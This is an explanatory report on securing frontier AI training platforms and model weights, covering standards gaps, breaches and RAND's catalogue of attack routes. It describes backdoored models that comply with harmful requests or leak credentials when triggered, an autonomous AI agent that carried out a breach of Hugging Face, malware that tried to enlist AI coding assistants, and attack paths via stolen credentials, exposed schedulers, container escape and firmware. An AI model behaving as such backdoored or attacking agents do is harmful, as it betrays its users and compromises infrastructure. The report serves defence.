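A confirmed backdoor doesn't prove that anyone broke into the platform. Hughes and colleagues created backdoors by mixing poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, usually 10% of the total and sometimes as little as 1%, and the platform worked as its operators intended. One resulting model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 82% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 23% when it was absent. Even perfect security against intruders would not have prevented this. Nor would it stop a model from behaving badly because its developer chose poor data or rewarded the wrong behaviour, so securing the platform can't replace behavioural testing.

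In a joint paper of October 2026 about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Their reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." An organisation should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file it received is the one the developer published before evaluating what the model does. If there is no signature, it should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

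Two recent demonstrations support this advice. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to put a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a coding tool and its trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In both cases, a signature from the original developer would no longer match the altered file, and the customer could detect the mismatch without knowing anything about the trigger.

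A signature on the finished file protects the model only after it is signed. If an intruder altered the weights during training, through a stolen account or by causing faults in memory, the developer would sign the altered weights, and every customer's signature check would succeed. To rule that out, the provenance record would have to cover the training run itself.

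## Why has the training platform had less attention than models, data and algorithms?

A developer cannot prove that a training run was secure until there is some agreement on what a secure platform is. Guo and Tomlinson conclude in their NIST draft that AI data centres still lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own. By contrast, developers regularly publish benchmark scores and safety evaluations of their models, so the platform seems to have had less attention.

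The evidence that the training platform has had less attention is thin. Nobody seems to have published a count comparing research papers on platform security with papers on models, data and algorithms, or a survey of how much space each gets in AI risk frameworks or in system cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models. Developers don't usually reveal what they spend on evaluations or on securing their clusters.

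The order in which NIST published its guidance is a small clue. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released draft guidance on benchmark tests for language models at the end of January 2026 (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*), six months before the draft on data centres. But these are only two documents from one agency, and Smith says consistent standards for benchmarks are in their infancy too.

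In July 2026, an attacker entered the model-sharing site Hugging Face through the pipeline that processes its datasets. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that such pipelines get almost no security scrutiny, because teams concentrate on applications and treat data infrastructure as "plumbing". This is one person's opinion, and Hugging Face's pipeline is not a frontier training cluster.

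The better-supported claim is narrower. Public security standards don't fit training clusters well, and two documents from 2026 explain where the problems are.

### Six gaps in common security standards

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that has a single owner and a single user and trains frontier models. The standards included NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, as well as the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a type of audit common among cloud companies. The Foundation identified six gaps and concluded that the most common standards work well in the settings they were written for, but were not written with AI training in mind.

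Conventional security concentrates on the boundary of the data centre, where a firewall can inspect the traffic entering and leaving. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic flows between servers inside that boundary. Operators often divide a network into compartments so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others, but this helps less when the servers have to exchange gradients at every training step.

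The management plane is the second gap. An intruder who controls it can spread from one machine to the whole cluster. The Foundation recommends treating it as "Tier-0", a label security engineers use for systems that control all the others. Operators would isolate its network, restrict access to the BMCs and monitor them where possible.

Third, the accelerators, network cards and switches, with all their firmware, belong to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. Only a few companies sell the most important parts, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that some components come from China, and proposes that governments map these dependencies and move the supply chains to more trusted places.

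The fourth gap is that existing standards don't adequately cover who may read checkpoints or how to detect changes to them. More generally, the standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so an auditor could follow a standard carefully and examine the customer database without checking who can open the checkpoint directory.

The fifth gap is in detection and response. Monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with a training cluster, and a security team that suspects an intrusion has to weigh the risk against lost computing time. The sixth gap is in physical security. Electronic equipment emits faint signals that a sophisticated attacker nearby may be able to pick up, and outside classified facilities, data centre standards rarely require enough protection against this.

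The Foundation also found no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint manipulation. It recommends listing such incidents and preparing a response plan for each. It also suggests writing an overlay, a document that adapts an existing standard to a particular setting, starting from the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53. NIST was already preparing overlays for AI systems, along with a Cyber AI Profile whose preliminary draft was open for comments until 30 January 2026. The Foundation wants to extend this work to the infrastructure.

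This is a careful expert reading of the standards, but it doesn't show how often the gaps have led to a compromise or whether frontier developers leave them open. The Foundation argues that a developer must either treat its cluster like an ordinary data centre or invent its own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess.

### NIST's comparison with supercomputers

NIST started from its existing security guidance for high-performance computing (HPC) systems, the large machines that scientists use for simulations. HPC systems and AI data centres have much in common, including thousands of servers on fast networks, and NIST divides both into four zones for access, management, computing and storage. SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, examines how AI data centres differ from HPC systems and which threats result from those differences.

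AI data centres pack more accelerators into each server and calculate at lower precision, but these mainly technical differences have little effect on security by themselves. The access zone matters more because it may have to handle requests from the public, bring in outside datasets and share models with other organisations, all of which expose it to more attacks. The management zone therefore needs more monitoring. These differences are greatest in a facility that both trains and serves models, and much smaller in one that only trains them.

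The draft then describes 14 threats and challenges:

| Threat or challenge | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Scale | Hardware fails daily or even hourly, and monitoring becomes harder |
| Data and provenance | Attackers may steal models and datasets, or poison the data |
| Compliance and audits | Occasional audits cannot keep up with constantly changing systems |
| Virtual machines and containers | An intruder may break out of one and reach the host |
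| Denial of service | Attackers may overload services, delay data or disrupt power and cooling |
| Prompts | Attackers may imitate a model through queries or override its instructions |
| Supply chain | Hardware, software, datasets or ready-made models may arrive compromised |
| Shared facilities | Users, model owners and operators may not trust each other |
| Insiders | Employees, contractors and AI agents may misuse legitimate access |
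| Silent data corruption | A defective chip may return wrong results without an error |
| Growing attack surface | New components add weaknesses, and AI speeds up attacks |
| Training across several sites | Attackers may intercept traffic between data centres |
| Firmware | Malicious firmware escapes many controls in the operating system |
| Accelerators | Memory may retain another user's data, and memory attacks may damage a model |

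Most of these apply to training, though the prompt attacks concern deployed models. Silent data corruption can happen without an attacker, but it belongs in the list because it can alter a model's calculations unnoticed, and a developer may find it hard to tell a faulty chip from sabotage. The entry on shared facilities covers a problem that the Foundation deliberately left out. When several customers use the same data centre, the model's owner has to protect its weights from the operator and the other customers, while the operator has to protect itself from malicious code that any customer may bring in.

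The countermeasures are less specific than the threats. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which means checking every request, even one from inside the network, along with extensive logging and human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into production. They also recommend a hardware root of trust, which is a tamper-resistant component that checks software before it runs, and confidential computing, which isolates data while it is in use, even from the operator. But the draft sets no minimum requirements that an auditor could check. For example, it mentions that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but doesn't suggest a limit.

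Guo and Tomlinson present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, so this reflects how early the work is more than a defect in it. They also leave the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a related project. The comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and the July text is apparently still the latest version.

Compliance would be voluntary for private companies, but in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that the final version may be included in government contracts, as SP 800-53 was. It also notes that the draft puts more of the burden on data centre operators than on model owners and users.

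NIST has also started work on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to adapt the agency's general incident-response guide for AI, with related guidance on models, training data and supporting infrastructure. If carried out, these plans would partly fill the fifth gap the Foundation identified.

### Possible reasons for the gap

One explanation is that model evaluation and infrastructure security are different professions. Evaluators need to know machine learning and statistics, while people who secure clusters need to know about firmware, networks and access control. CAISI issued the benchmark guidance, but it produced the data centre draft with NIST's computer security specialists. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the organisers of a July 2026 workshop came from both parts of NIST and from the US military's supercomputing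 programme. Researchers who never use the management plane also have little reason to think about it.

This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because programmers and data centre staff are also different professions in ordinary IT, where the Foundation considers the standards effective. Large training clusters may be too new for the two groups to have worked out common rules.

What developers can safely publish probably matters more. A developer can announce a good benchmark score without revealing much, whereas details of how it protects its checkpoints would help an attacker. Outsiders can also study a model's behaviour much more easily than the platform that trained it. Hughes and colleagues could build their own backdoored models, but very few academics have a cluster of 10,000 accelerators on which they are allowed to test attacks.

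Security is also hard to express as a score. According to Smith's summary of NIST's draft guidance, benchmarks are most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet, so a cluster that withstood one team of testers may not withstand the next. All this could explain why there is little published research, but we can't infer from it how hard developers work on security in private, because even an excellent security team would publish few papers.

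A more technical explanation is that ordinary inspection cannot handle the traffic inside a cluster. An inspection system would have to read about 770 GB per second, spread over many connections, to keep up with the weight transfer reported in *fabric-lib*, even at one byte per weight. The traffic also often uses remote direct memory access, in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory almost without involving the operating system. The data may therefore never pass through security software on the server. The Foundation says the points where an operator would normally inspect traffic and enforce rules don't exist in these networks.

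Because of heavy traffic, operators cannot just buy the monitoring tools that banks use. The traffic doesn't explain weak protection elsewhere, because the management network carries far less data and operators can control the connections that leave the building.

Interrupting a training run to investigate a security problem is also expensive. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator per hour, stopping 16,384 accelerators for one day costs about $1.2 million, apart from the lost time. Disconnecting a single suspicious server can stop the whole run until a spare replaces it. A security team therefore needs a good reason to intervene, and it may have to decide before it knows whether the anomaly is an attack or an ordinary hardware fault. Competition adds to the pressure to avoid delays. RAND, a US research institute, writes that competition raises doubts about whether companies' voluntary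 security measures are adequate.

However, many useful precautions don't require stopping a training run. An operator can isolate the management network and restrict access to checkpoints before training begins. The desire to avoid delays explains postponed firmware updates and reluctance to investigate better than it explains poor access control.

A theft can also harm people other than the developer. If a foreign government stole a powerful model and used it against the public, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. IFP, a think tank in Washington, calls this a market failure and wants the government to work with industry on better security. RAND agrees there is a case for considering government action but warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation, burden small companies and harm US competitiveness.

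### The record on stolen weights

Security budgets often grow after an incident, but as of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two break-ins at Fireworks AI in October 2026 have made it less clear whether that is still true. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor.

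Fireworks discovered the first break-in on 6 October. An intruder had used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The company initially said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries (Infobae, *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). But on 9 November it said that, for a limited number of customers, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). "Incomplete" could mean that the models' training was unfinished or that the intruder copied only part of the files.

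The second break-in began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later, the intruder reached those machines and ran an unauthorised job on them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the exposed material as internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks, lists model weights among the exposed material. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also reports that the incident affected weights.

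Outsiders therefore probably gained access to some customers' weights, though it is less certain that they took complete, usable copies. Fireworks is also a hosting company, and much of its business is running open-weight models that anyone can download, so the case is not evidence that anyone has stolen a leading developer's secret model. But it does show how long a victim may need to find out what an intruder reached. Fireworks at first had no evidence of access to models, and it took about a month to confirm that models were affected. The phrase "other AI-related data" also illustrates the Foundation's complaint about vocabulary, since it could mean anything from a log file to a complete set of weights.

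Most criminals currently seem to want something other than the training platform. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents between October and early November 2026, and in several cases the attackers were after keys that give access to AI models. They made about 800,000 requests to Amazon's model service in 30 hours with one stolen key and about 1.7 million in 13 hours with another, Infobae reports. Wiz estimated that these two cases alone cost more than $100,000 at list prices. A stolen key is convenient because the victim pays for the accelerators, whereas someone who steals the weights of a trillion-weight model has to find several expensive accelerators to run it on.

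A government that steals a model may have its own accelerators to run it on and would have no reason to announce the theft. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that ordinary criminals have not made a business of stealing frontier weights, but only weak evidence that governments have not stolen any.

### The case for ordinary cloud security

Some people hold that training clusters need only the known methods of cloud security, properly applied. Recent incidents largely support this view. The Fireworks intruders used internal credentials in one case and a compromised supplier in the other. At Hugging Face, the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the software that processed it, then obtained internal datasets and credentials. An autonomous AI system carried out the attack in more than 17,000 recorded actions, and OpenAI later found that its own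 agents were probably responsible, but the weaknesses were familiar. SC Media reports that Hugging Face has since fixed the flaws, replaced the exposed credentials and found no evidence that anyone changed its public models.

As far as is known, none of these attackers needed to break into an accelerator or read its internal traffic. A developer with limited time would do well to start with credentials, suppliers and software flaws. The Foundation is largely consistent with this, since it describes many existing controls as essential and proposes building on SP 800-53 rather than replacing it.

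The argument is weaker when the attacker is a capable state. Good passwords and timely updates are little help if the firmware was malicious on delivery, and a conventional audit can miss a checkpoint that its standard doesn't define as critical data. Known methods must also be adapted to a new kind of machine. "Monitor the network" is sound advice for an office, but the operator of a training cluster must first decide which network to monitor, at which point, and with what equipment.

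Others argue that training clusters are already better protected than the systems that serve finished models. The 2026 paper *CloakLM* takes this view and leaves defence during training to future work. The view is reasonable, because a serving system has to accept requests from strangers and may run in many locations, each with a complete copy of the weights. A training cluster can have a few known users and very few outside connections.

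How much this protects a cluster depends on how people use it. Researchers constantly change the training code and load new datasets, and checkpoints go to other machines for evaluation and backup. The second Fireworks break-in reached development machines through the company that hosted them, and the Hugging Face attack began with a dataset. A training cluster may well have fewer ways in than a public service, but some of them are open to people and files that its operators trust.

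## How could an attacker reach the weights through software, accounts or staff?

Programs and people read a model's weights constantly during training, and an intruder who takes over one of those programs or a person's account gets the same access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contains the most detailed public list of attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It describes 38 of them in nine categories. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies.

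Four of the categories are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less protected copy. A fifth covers AI-specific attacks, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and "human intelligence", which includes bribery and extortion.

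RAND found evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in real attacks. Those attacks were on digital systems of all kinds, so they don't show that anyone has stolen model weights this way. The list leaves out methods used mainly to alter a model, such as poisoning its training data.

### Which attackers can do what

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources they can put into a single operation:

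| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
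| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal groups, which have far more money and expertise, because it thinks defending against insiders takes a comparable investment. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each class is to succeed with each method. These are some of the estimates most relevant to training:

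| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a known flaw the victim hasn't patched | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Use exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Expand access already gained | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Find a less secure copy of the data | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
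| Find flaws in machine-learning software | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Compromise code the developer builds on | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribe an employee or win their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Get an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so its estimates are not the chances of stealing a model. If a theft takes three independent steps with a 70% chance each, the chance of completing all three is about 34%. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-protected developer should do better.

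However, each estimate is for a single operation. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. RAND also warns that the figures may be too low, because victims don't discover every attack and most state operations its interviewees knew of never became public.

The experts largely agreed about software flaws and credentials but disagreed much more about suppliers and human intelligence. They also agreed that the estimates for AI-specific attacks are very uncertain. The estimates in the last three rows of the table are therefore less reliable than those in the first three.

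For a criminal group, 13 of the 38 methods have an estimated chance of succeeding of at least 60%. Five use software flaws or credentials, three are specific to AI, two go through suppliers, and two rely on bribing or extorting people. Only one, planting a portable device, involves physical intrusion. This further supports the view that developers should start with ordinary cloud security.

The following four routes show how an attacker could combine separate methods to get from a first foothold to readable weights. Some steps are supported by more evidence than others.

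### Stolen credentials

The parts of a training environment have to log in to each other, so passwords and access keys accumulate in it. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes seven ways to exploit this. He and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red used these methods on clients, who hire the team to attack their systems as a test.

The targets were four parts of a typical environment: notebooks (interactive documents in which researchers write and run code), the cloud machines used for training, the storage for the results, and the model registry, a catalogue that usually contains the best versions of each model.

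One of the attacks began with a phishing message that gave the team access to a client's network. The team gained higher privileges there, moved to a data scientist's workstation, and found the scientist's login for Azure ML, Microsoft's machine-learning service. A notebook in that account contained an unencrypted password for MLflow, a program that tracks training runs and models. The password let the team list and download the models in the registry. Disk encryption would not have prevented this, because the login was valid.

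In another, even shorter route, the attacker finds keys for Amazon's cloud in an organisation's public code repository and uses them to download models from SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. The keys only need permission to read the storage and the registry. An organisation might hand out such keys freely because they can't delete or change anything.

If the stolen keys also give write access to the storage, the attacker can replace a model file. Some models are saved in Pickle, a Python file format that can contain code as well as data. X-Force Red put its own code into such a file, and the code ran when another machine loaded the model. This gives an attacker control of that machine. Planting a backdoor in the weights is a different attack, which Hawkins does not demonstrate.

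In a third case, the team found an access token for the client's source code on a shared drive and used it to change a file in a training project. When the client's systems fetched and ran the new version, the team gained control of the SageMaker machine it ran on. Someone who can edit the training code may therefore not need separate access to the training machines. Such machines often have other passwords in their environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start.

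All seven attacks require valid credentials, and X-Force Red had the owners' permission. Hawkins reports no cases of criminals stealing weights this way. He also does not name the clients, whose security may have been much weaker than a frontier developer's. The closest criminal case is probably the first break-in at Fireworks AI, which also relied on internal credentials.

A frontier model is also harder to copy out than the models in most company registries because it is larger. Copying 2 TB takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a limit on outgoing data could make this much slower.

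Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, would stop someone who has only a researcher's password. RAND includes it even in SL1, its lowest security level. But it's less useful against theft of an access token, which proves that a login has already taken place. One of Hawkins's scenarios begins with such a theft. Multi-factor authentication also doesn't protect a password that a program uses on its own, such as the one in the notebook.

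Giving programs short-lived credentials with very narrow permissions would most reliably block this route. For example, a notebook that has to record its results doesn't need permission to download every model in the registry. If its credentials only let it record results, an intruder who steals them can't use them to read the weights.

### An exposed job scheduler

A job scheduler runs whatever code its users submit, so an attacker who can submit a job may not need to break into the training machines. Attackers did this on a large scale with Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines. Developers use Ray to train models and to run finished ones. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it.

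Ray did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could connect to a cluster's dashboard over the network could run any program on the cluster. In late 2023, security researchers reported this flaw and four others to Anyscale. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed that this one, CVE-2023-48022, was a vulnerability. The company argued that Ray is meant to run code and that users should run Ray only inside a closed network.

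Anyscale's position is defensible, but many users did not follow the advice. Some ready-made configurations made the dashboard accept connections from every network the machine was on, including the internet if no firewall blocked them. Many security scanners ignore disputed flaws, so they did not warn about this one, despite its severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw in a campaign it named ShadowRay. They had been doing so since at least 5 September 2023, before the flaw became public. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, gives the same starting month. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, some of them belonging to medical companies and universities. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and copied password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system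 stores its passwords. The machines also had credentials for cloud accounts, databases and private model repositories on Hugging Face.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024 and which Oligo discovered in early November 2025. By then, the number of Ray servers reachable from the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 230,000. Oligo had confirmed only a portion of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys meant to attract attackers.

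The new attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to start their program on every machine in a cluster. The program used only about 60% of the processors, which made it harder to notice. The attackers also used infected clusters to search for further victims. They distributed their software from GitLab until it removed their account on 5 November, then moved to GitHub within days. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours.

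Some of the compromised machines held model weights, and one was connected to a shared drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers had taken database credentials. They write that the attackers could also have stolen the models, but they don't present evidence that this happened. For a criminal who wants money quickly, mining cryptocurrency on someone else's accelerators is easier than finding a buyer for an unfamiliar company's model.

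Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has some interest in making the threat look large. But much of its evidence is fairly direct. The attackers' commands were visible in the job histories of compromised clusters, and successive versions of their software were in public repositories.

A firewall that blocks outside connections to the dashboard would have stopped both campaigns from entering this way. Oligo also recommends putting a login check in front of the dashboard. Ray now seems to offer one, since an entry in OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, links to Ray's instructions for token authentication. Operators still have to make sure their clusters use it.

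A frontier developer's scheduler needs a login check even though it is unlikely to be open to the internet. If it accepts jobs from any machine on the internal network without a login, an intruder who takes over one employee's laptop, for example through phishing, may be able to bypass the firewall and submit jobs to the whole cluster.

### Escape from a container

Even if an attacker is allowed to run jobs on a GPU server, a container is supposed to confine those jobs. Containers on the same server have separate files and programs but share the operating system's kernel, the part that controls the hardware. A cloud provider may run several customers' containers on one server, and a developer may do the same with its own research projects.

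The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to the server's GPUs, and parts of it run with high privileges outside the container. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which NVIDIA rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. While the toolkit prepared a container, one of its privileged components accepted a setting from the container's image, the package the container starts from. A malicious image could use this setting to run code with full control of the server.

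The attacker only needed to be able to start a container from an image of their choice. Many cloud services sell this ability to any customer. Inside a developer's own cluster, a stolen researcher account or a harmful image that a researcher downloaded in good faith might be enough.

Wiz demonstrated the escape, but the next steps toward the weights are inferred from how training servers work. An attacker with full control of the server could read any weights in its host memory, files that other containers have open, and the credentials those containers use to log in to storage. On a cluster that splits the model across many servers, the credentials may be more useful than the memory because they may give access to complete checkpoints.

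NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, so installing the update blocks this particular route. Operators who haven't installed it fit the first row of RAND's estimates, where even amateurs have a 40–60% chance of success. Operators don't necessarily have to stop a healthy training run to update, because large runs crash regularly and they could update the servers then. However, a change in the middle of a run may cause other problems.

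More flaws of this kind are likely, so an operator can better separate customers who don't trust each other by giving each one a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, or an entire server, instead of a container. Attackers sometimes escape from virtual machines too, but this is generally harder. Whole servers cost more if a customer can't keep all the GPUs busy. A frontier training run uses all the accelerators in its servers anyway, so the developer can keep other jobs off them at little extra cost.

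### A poisoned software package

An attacker can also get code into the developer's systems by poisoning a software package that the developer's own staff install. Training software depends on many packages written by other people, which depend on further packages, and an installation program usually downloads them all automatically. Code in any of them can run with the permissions of the person or program that installs the package.

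On 26 August 2025, for example, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, and several related packages. These versions were available for about five hours, and anyone who installed them also ran a program that searched the computer for passwords, access tokens and private keys. The program then uploaded what it found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. If the computer had an AI coding assistant installed, the program also tried to use it in the search.

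Nx is mainly a tool for web developers, and nobody has shown that the attack gave anyone access to model weights. But the attacker stole the kind of keys that X-Force Red started from. An engineer who uses the same laptop to build a website and to manage training runs could have lost the keys to both. The attacker would then have had to find the one that opened a model store among the many stolen keys, and use it before the owner replaced it.

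An older case involved PyTorch, a framework that many developers use to write their training code. PyTorch publishes a new test version every night. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public Python package index under the name of one of PyTorch's own components, torchtriton. For five days, people who installed the test version on Linux with Python's standard installer got the attacker's package instead of the real component.

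The false package collected system information, private keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to the attacker. It could only send files smaller than about 100 kilobytes, so it could not have sent a checkpoint. But a private key fits within that limit, and might have allowed the attacker to download the checkpoint later.

RAND estimates that a criminal group would have a 60–80% chance of making progress by compromising code that the developer builds on, and that a state would have a more than 80% chance. These are among the estimates its experts disagreed on most. The two cases partly support them, because the attackers did get their code onto the machines of whoever happened to install the package, probably including some used for machine learning in the PyTorch case. Getting code into one chosen training cluster is harder, and neither case shows how often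 that would work.

Developers can protect against malicious packages by installing only those approved in advance. A developer can keep an internal copy of every package it needs, record a digital fingerprint of each approved version, and have the installation program reject anything else. This would have stopped both malicious releases if the developer had waited a few days before approving new versions. It wouldn't stop a malicious change that nobody notices for months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so urgent updates need a faster review. Blocking training machines from connecting to the internet adds further protection, because a malicious package then can't send out what it collects.

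### People who already have access

An employee with permission to read checkpoints doesn't need any of these routes. RAND's interviewees differed about many human threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. SL2, the security level meant to stop professional hackers working alone, does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

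The best-known court case concerns the platform rather than a model. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made GPUs more efficient for machine learning. In 2023, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to copy Google's large-scale computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs (Business Today, 2026).

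On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen material as thousands of pages of confidential information. It concerned the platform's hardware, which Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) lists as Google's own accelerators (TPUs), its GPUs, and its SmartNICs (network cards with their own processors). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) also refers to documents on AI chip technology. None of these accounts mentions model weights.

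Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the period in question. The seven convictions for trade-secret theft remain.

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today.

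Nobody can run one of Google's models with the documents Ding took. They could help a competitor build a similar platform, and they might help an attacker look for weaknesses in Google's platform, though there is no sign in these reports that anyone has tried. The case is firm evidence that a single engineer can take a leading developer's secrets, but only indirect evidence about the risk to its weights.

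Documents and weights also need different protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion to the study of weights, identifies 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI systems. It notes that some of this know-how fits into a brief conversation or is visible on a screen. Weights are far too large to steal in those ways. A limit on outgoing data that an employee would exceed by copying 2 TB might still allow thousands of pages of text through.

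Weights have nevertheless leaked through people with legitimate access. RAND's 2024 study counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta had given the first LLaMA model to approved researchers before a copy appeared online in March 2023. A model from the French developer Mistral also leaked in January 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft, perhaps because the leaks seem to have come from people who had received the weights with permission.

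Both leaks involved finished models that the developer had already sent to other organisations. Researchers inside a training cluster usually don't need their own copy of the weights, because they can start runs, evaluate checkpoints and look at the results through programs that read the weights for them. RAND recommends this arrangement from SL3 upwards, along with approval by more than one person for sensitive access. An employee who wanted to sell the weights would then have to persuade a colleague to help or find a flaw in the programs.

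## How could hardware, firmware or the cluster network expose the weights?

The operating system enforces most of the rules about who may log in to a training server and which files they may open, but it can apply them only to programs that run on top of it. Firmware starts earlier, influences which operating system loads, and on some machines can read memory without going through the operating system. An attacker who controls the firmware can therefore reach the weights without changing any passwords or permissions.

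A server that is using an encrypted drive has to keep the key in memory, so anyone who can read the memory can also read the drive. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers used such access in 2019 to recover the NotPetya malware's keys from the memory of a locked HPE server, through its baseboard management controller (BMC). The server's operating system cannot detect this access.

### Management controllers

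A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, separate from the server's. Anyone who logs in to it can also use the server's keyboard and screen remotely.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws in a widely used firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) and nine working attacks on it. From the controller, NVIDIA's security researchers changed the server's boot settings and got into its operating system without a user's password. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, was off on the test machine, but the researchers confirmed that they could also disable it through the controller.

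An attacker who did this on a training server could read its host memory and any checkpoints the server can open. A change to the boot settings takes effect only after a restart, but the attacker could wait for staff to restart the server.

Reading memory directly is harder to detect, but how well it works depends on the hardware. Moore describes a 16 MB window into memory on HPE's older iLO 4 controller. That is a tiny part of the two tebibytes in a server like Lablup's, but more than enough to hold a key or a password. Direct reading was harder on Supermicro boards, and a server can block it with an IOMMU, a hardware filter that limits which memory each device can reach.

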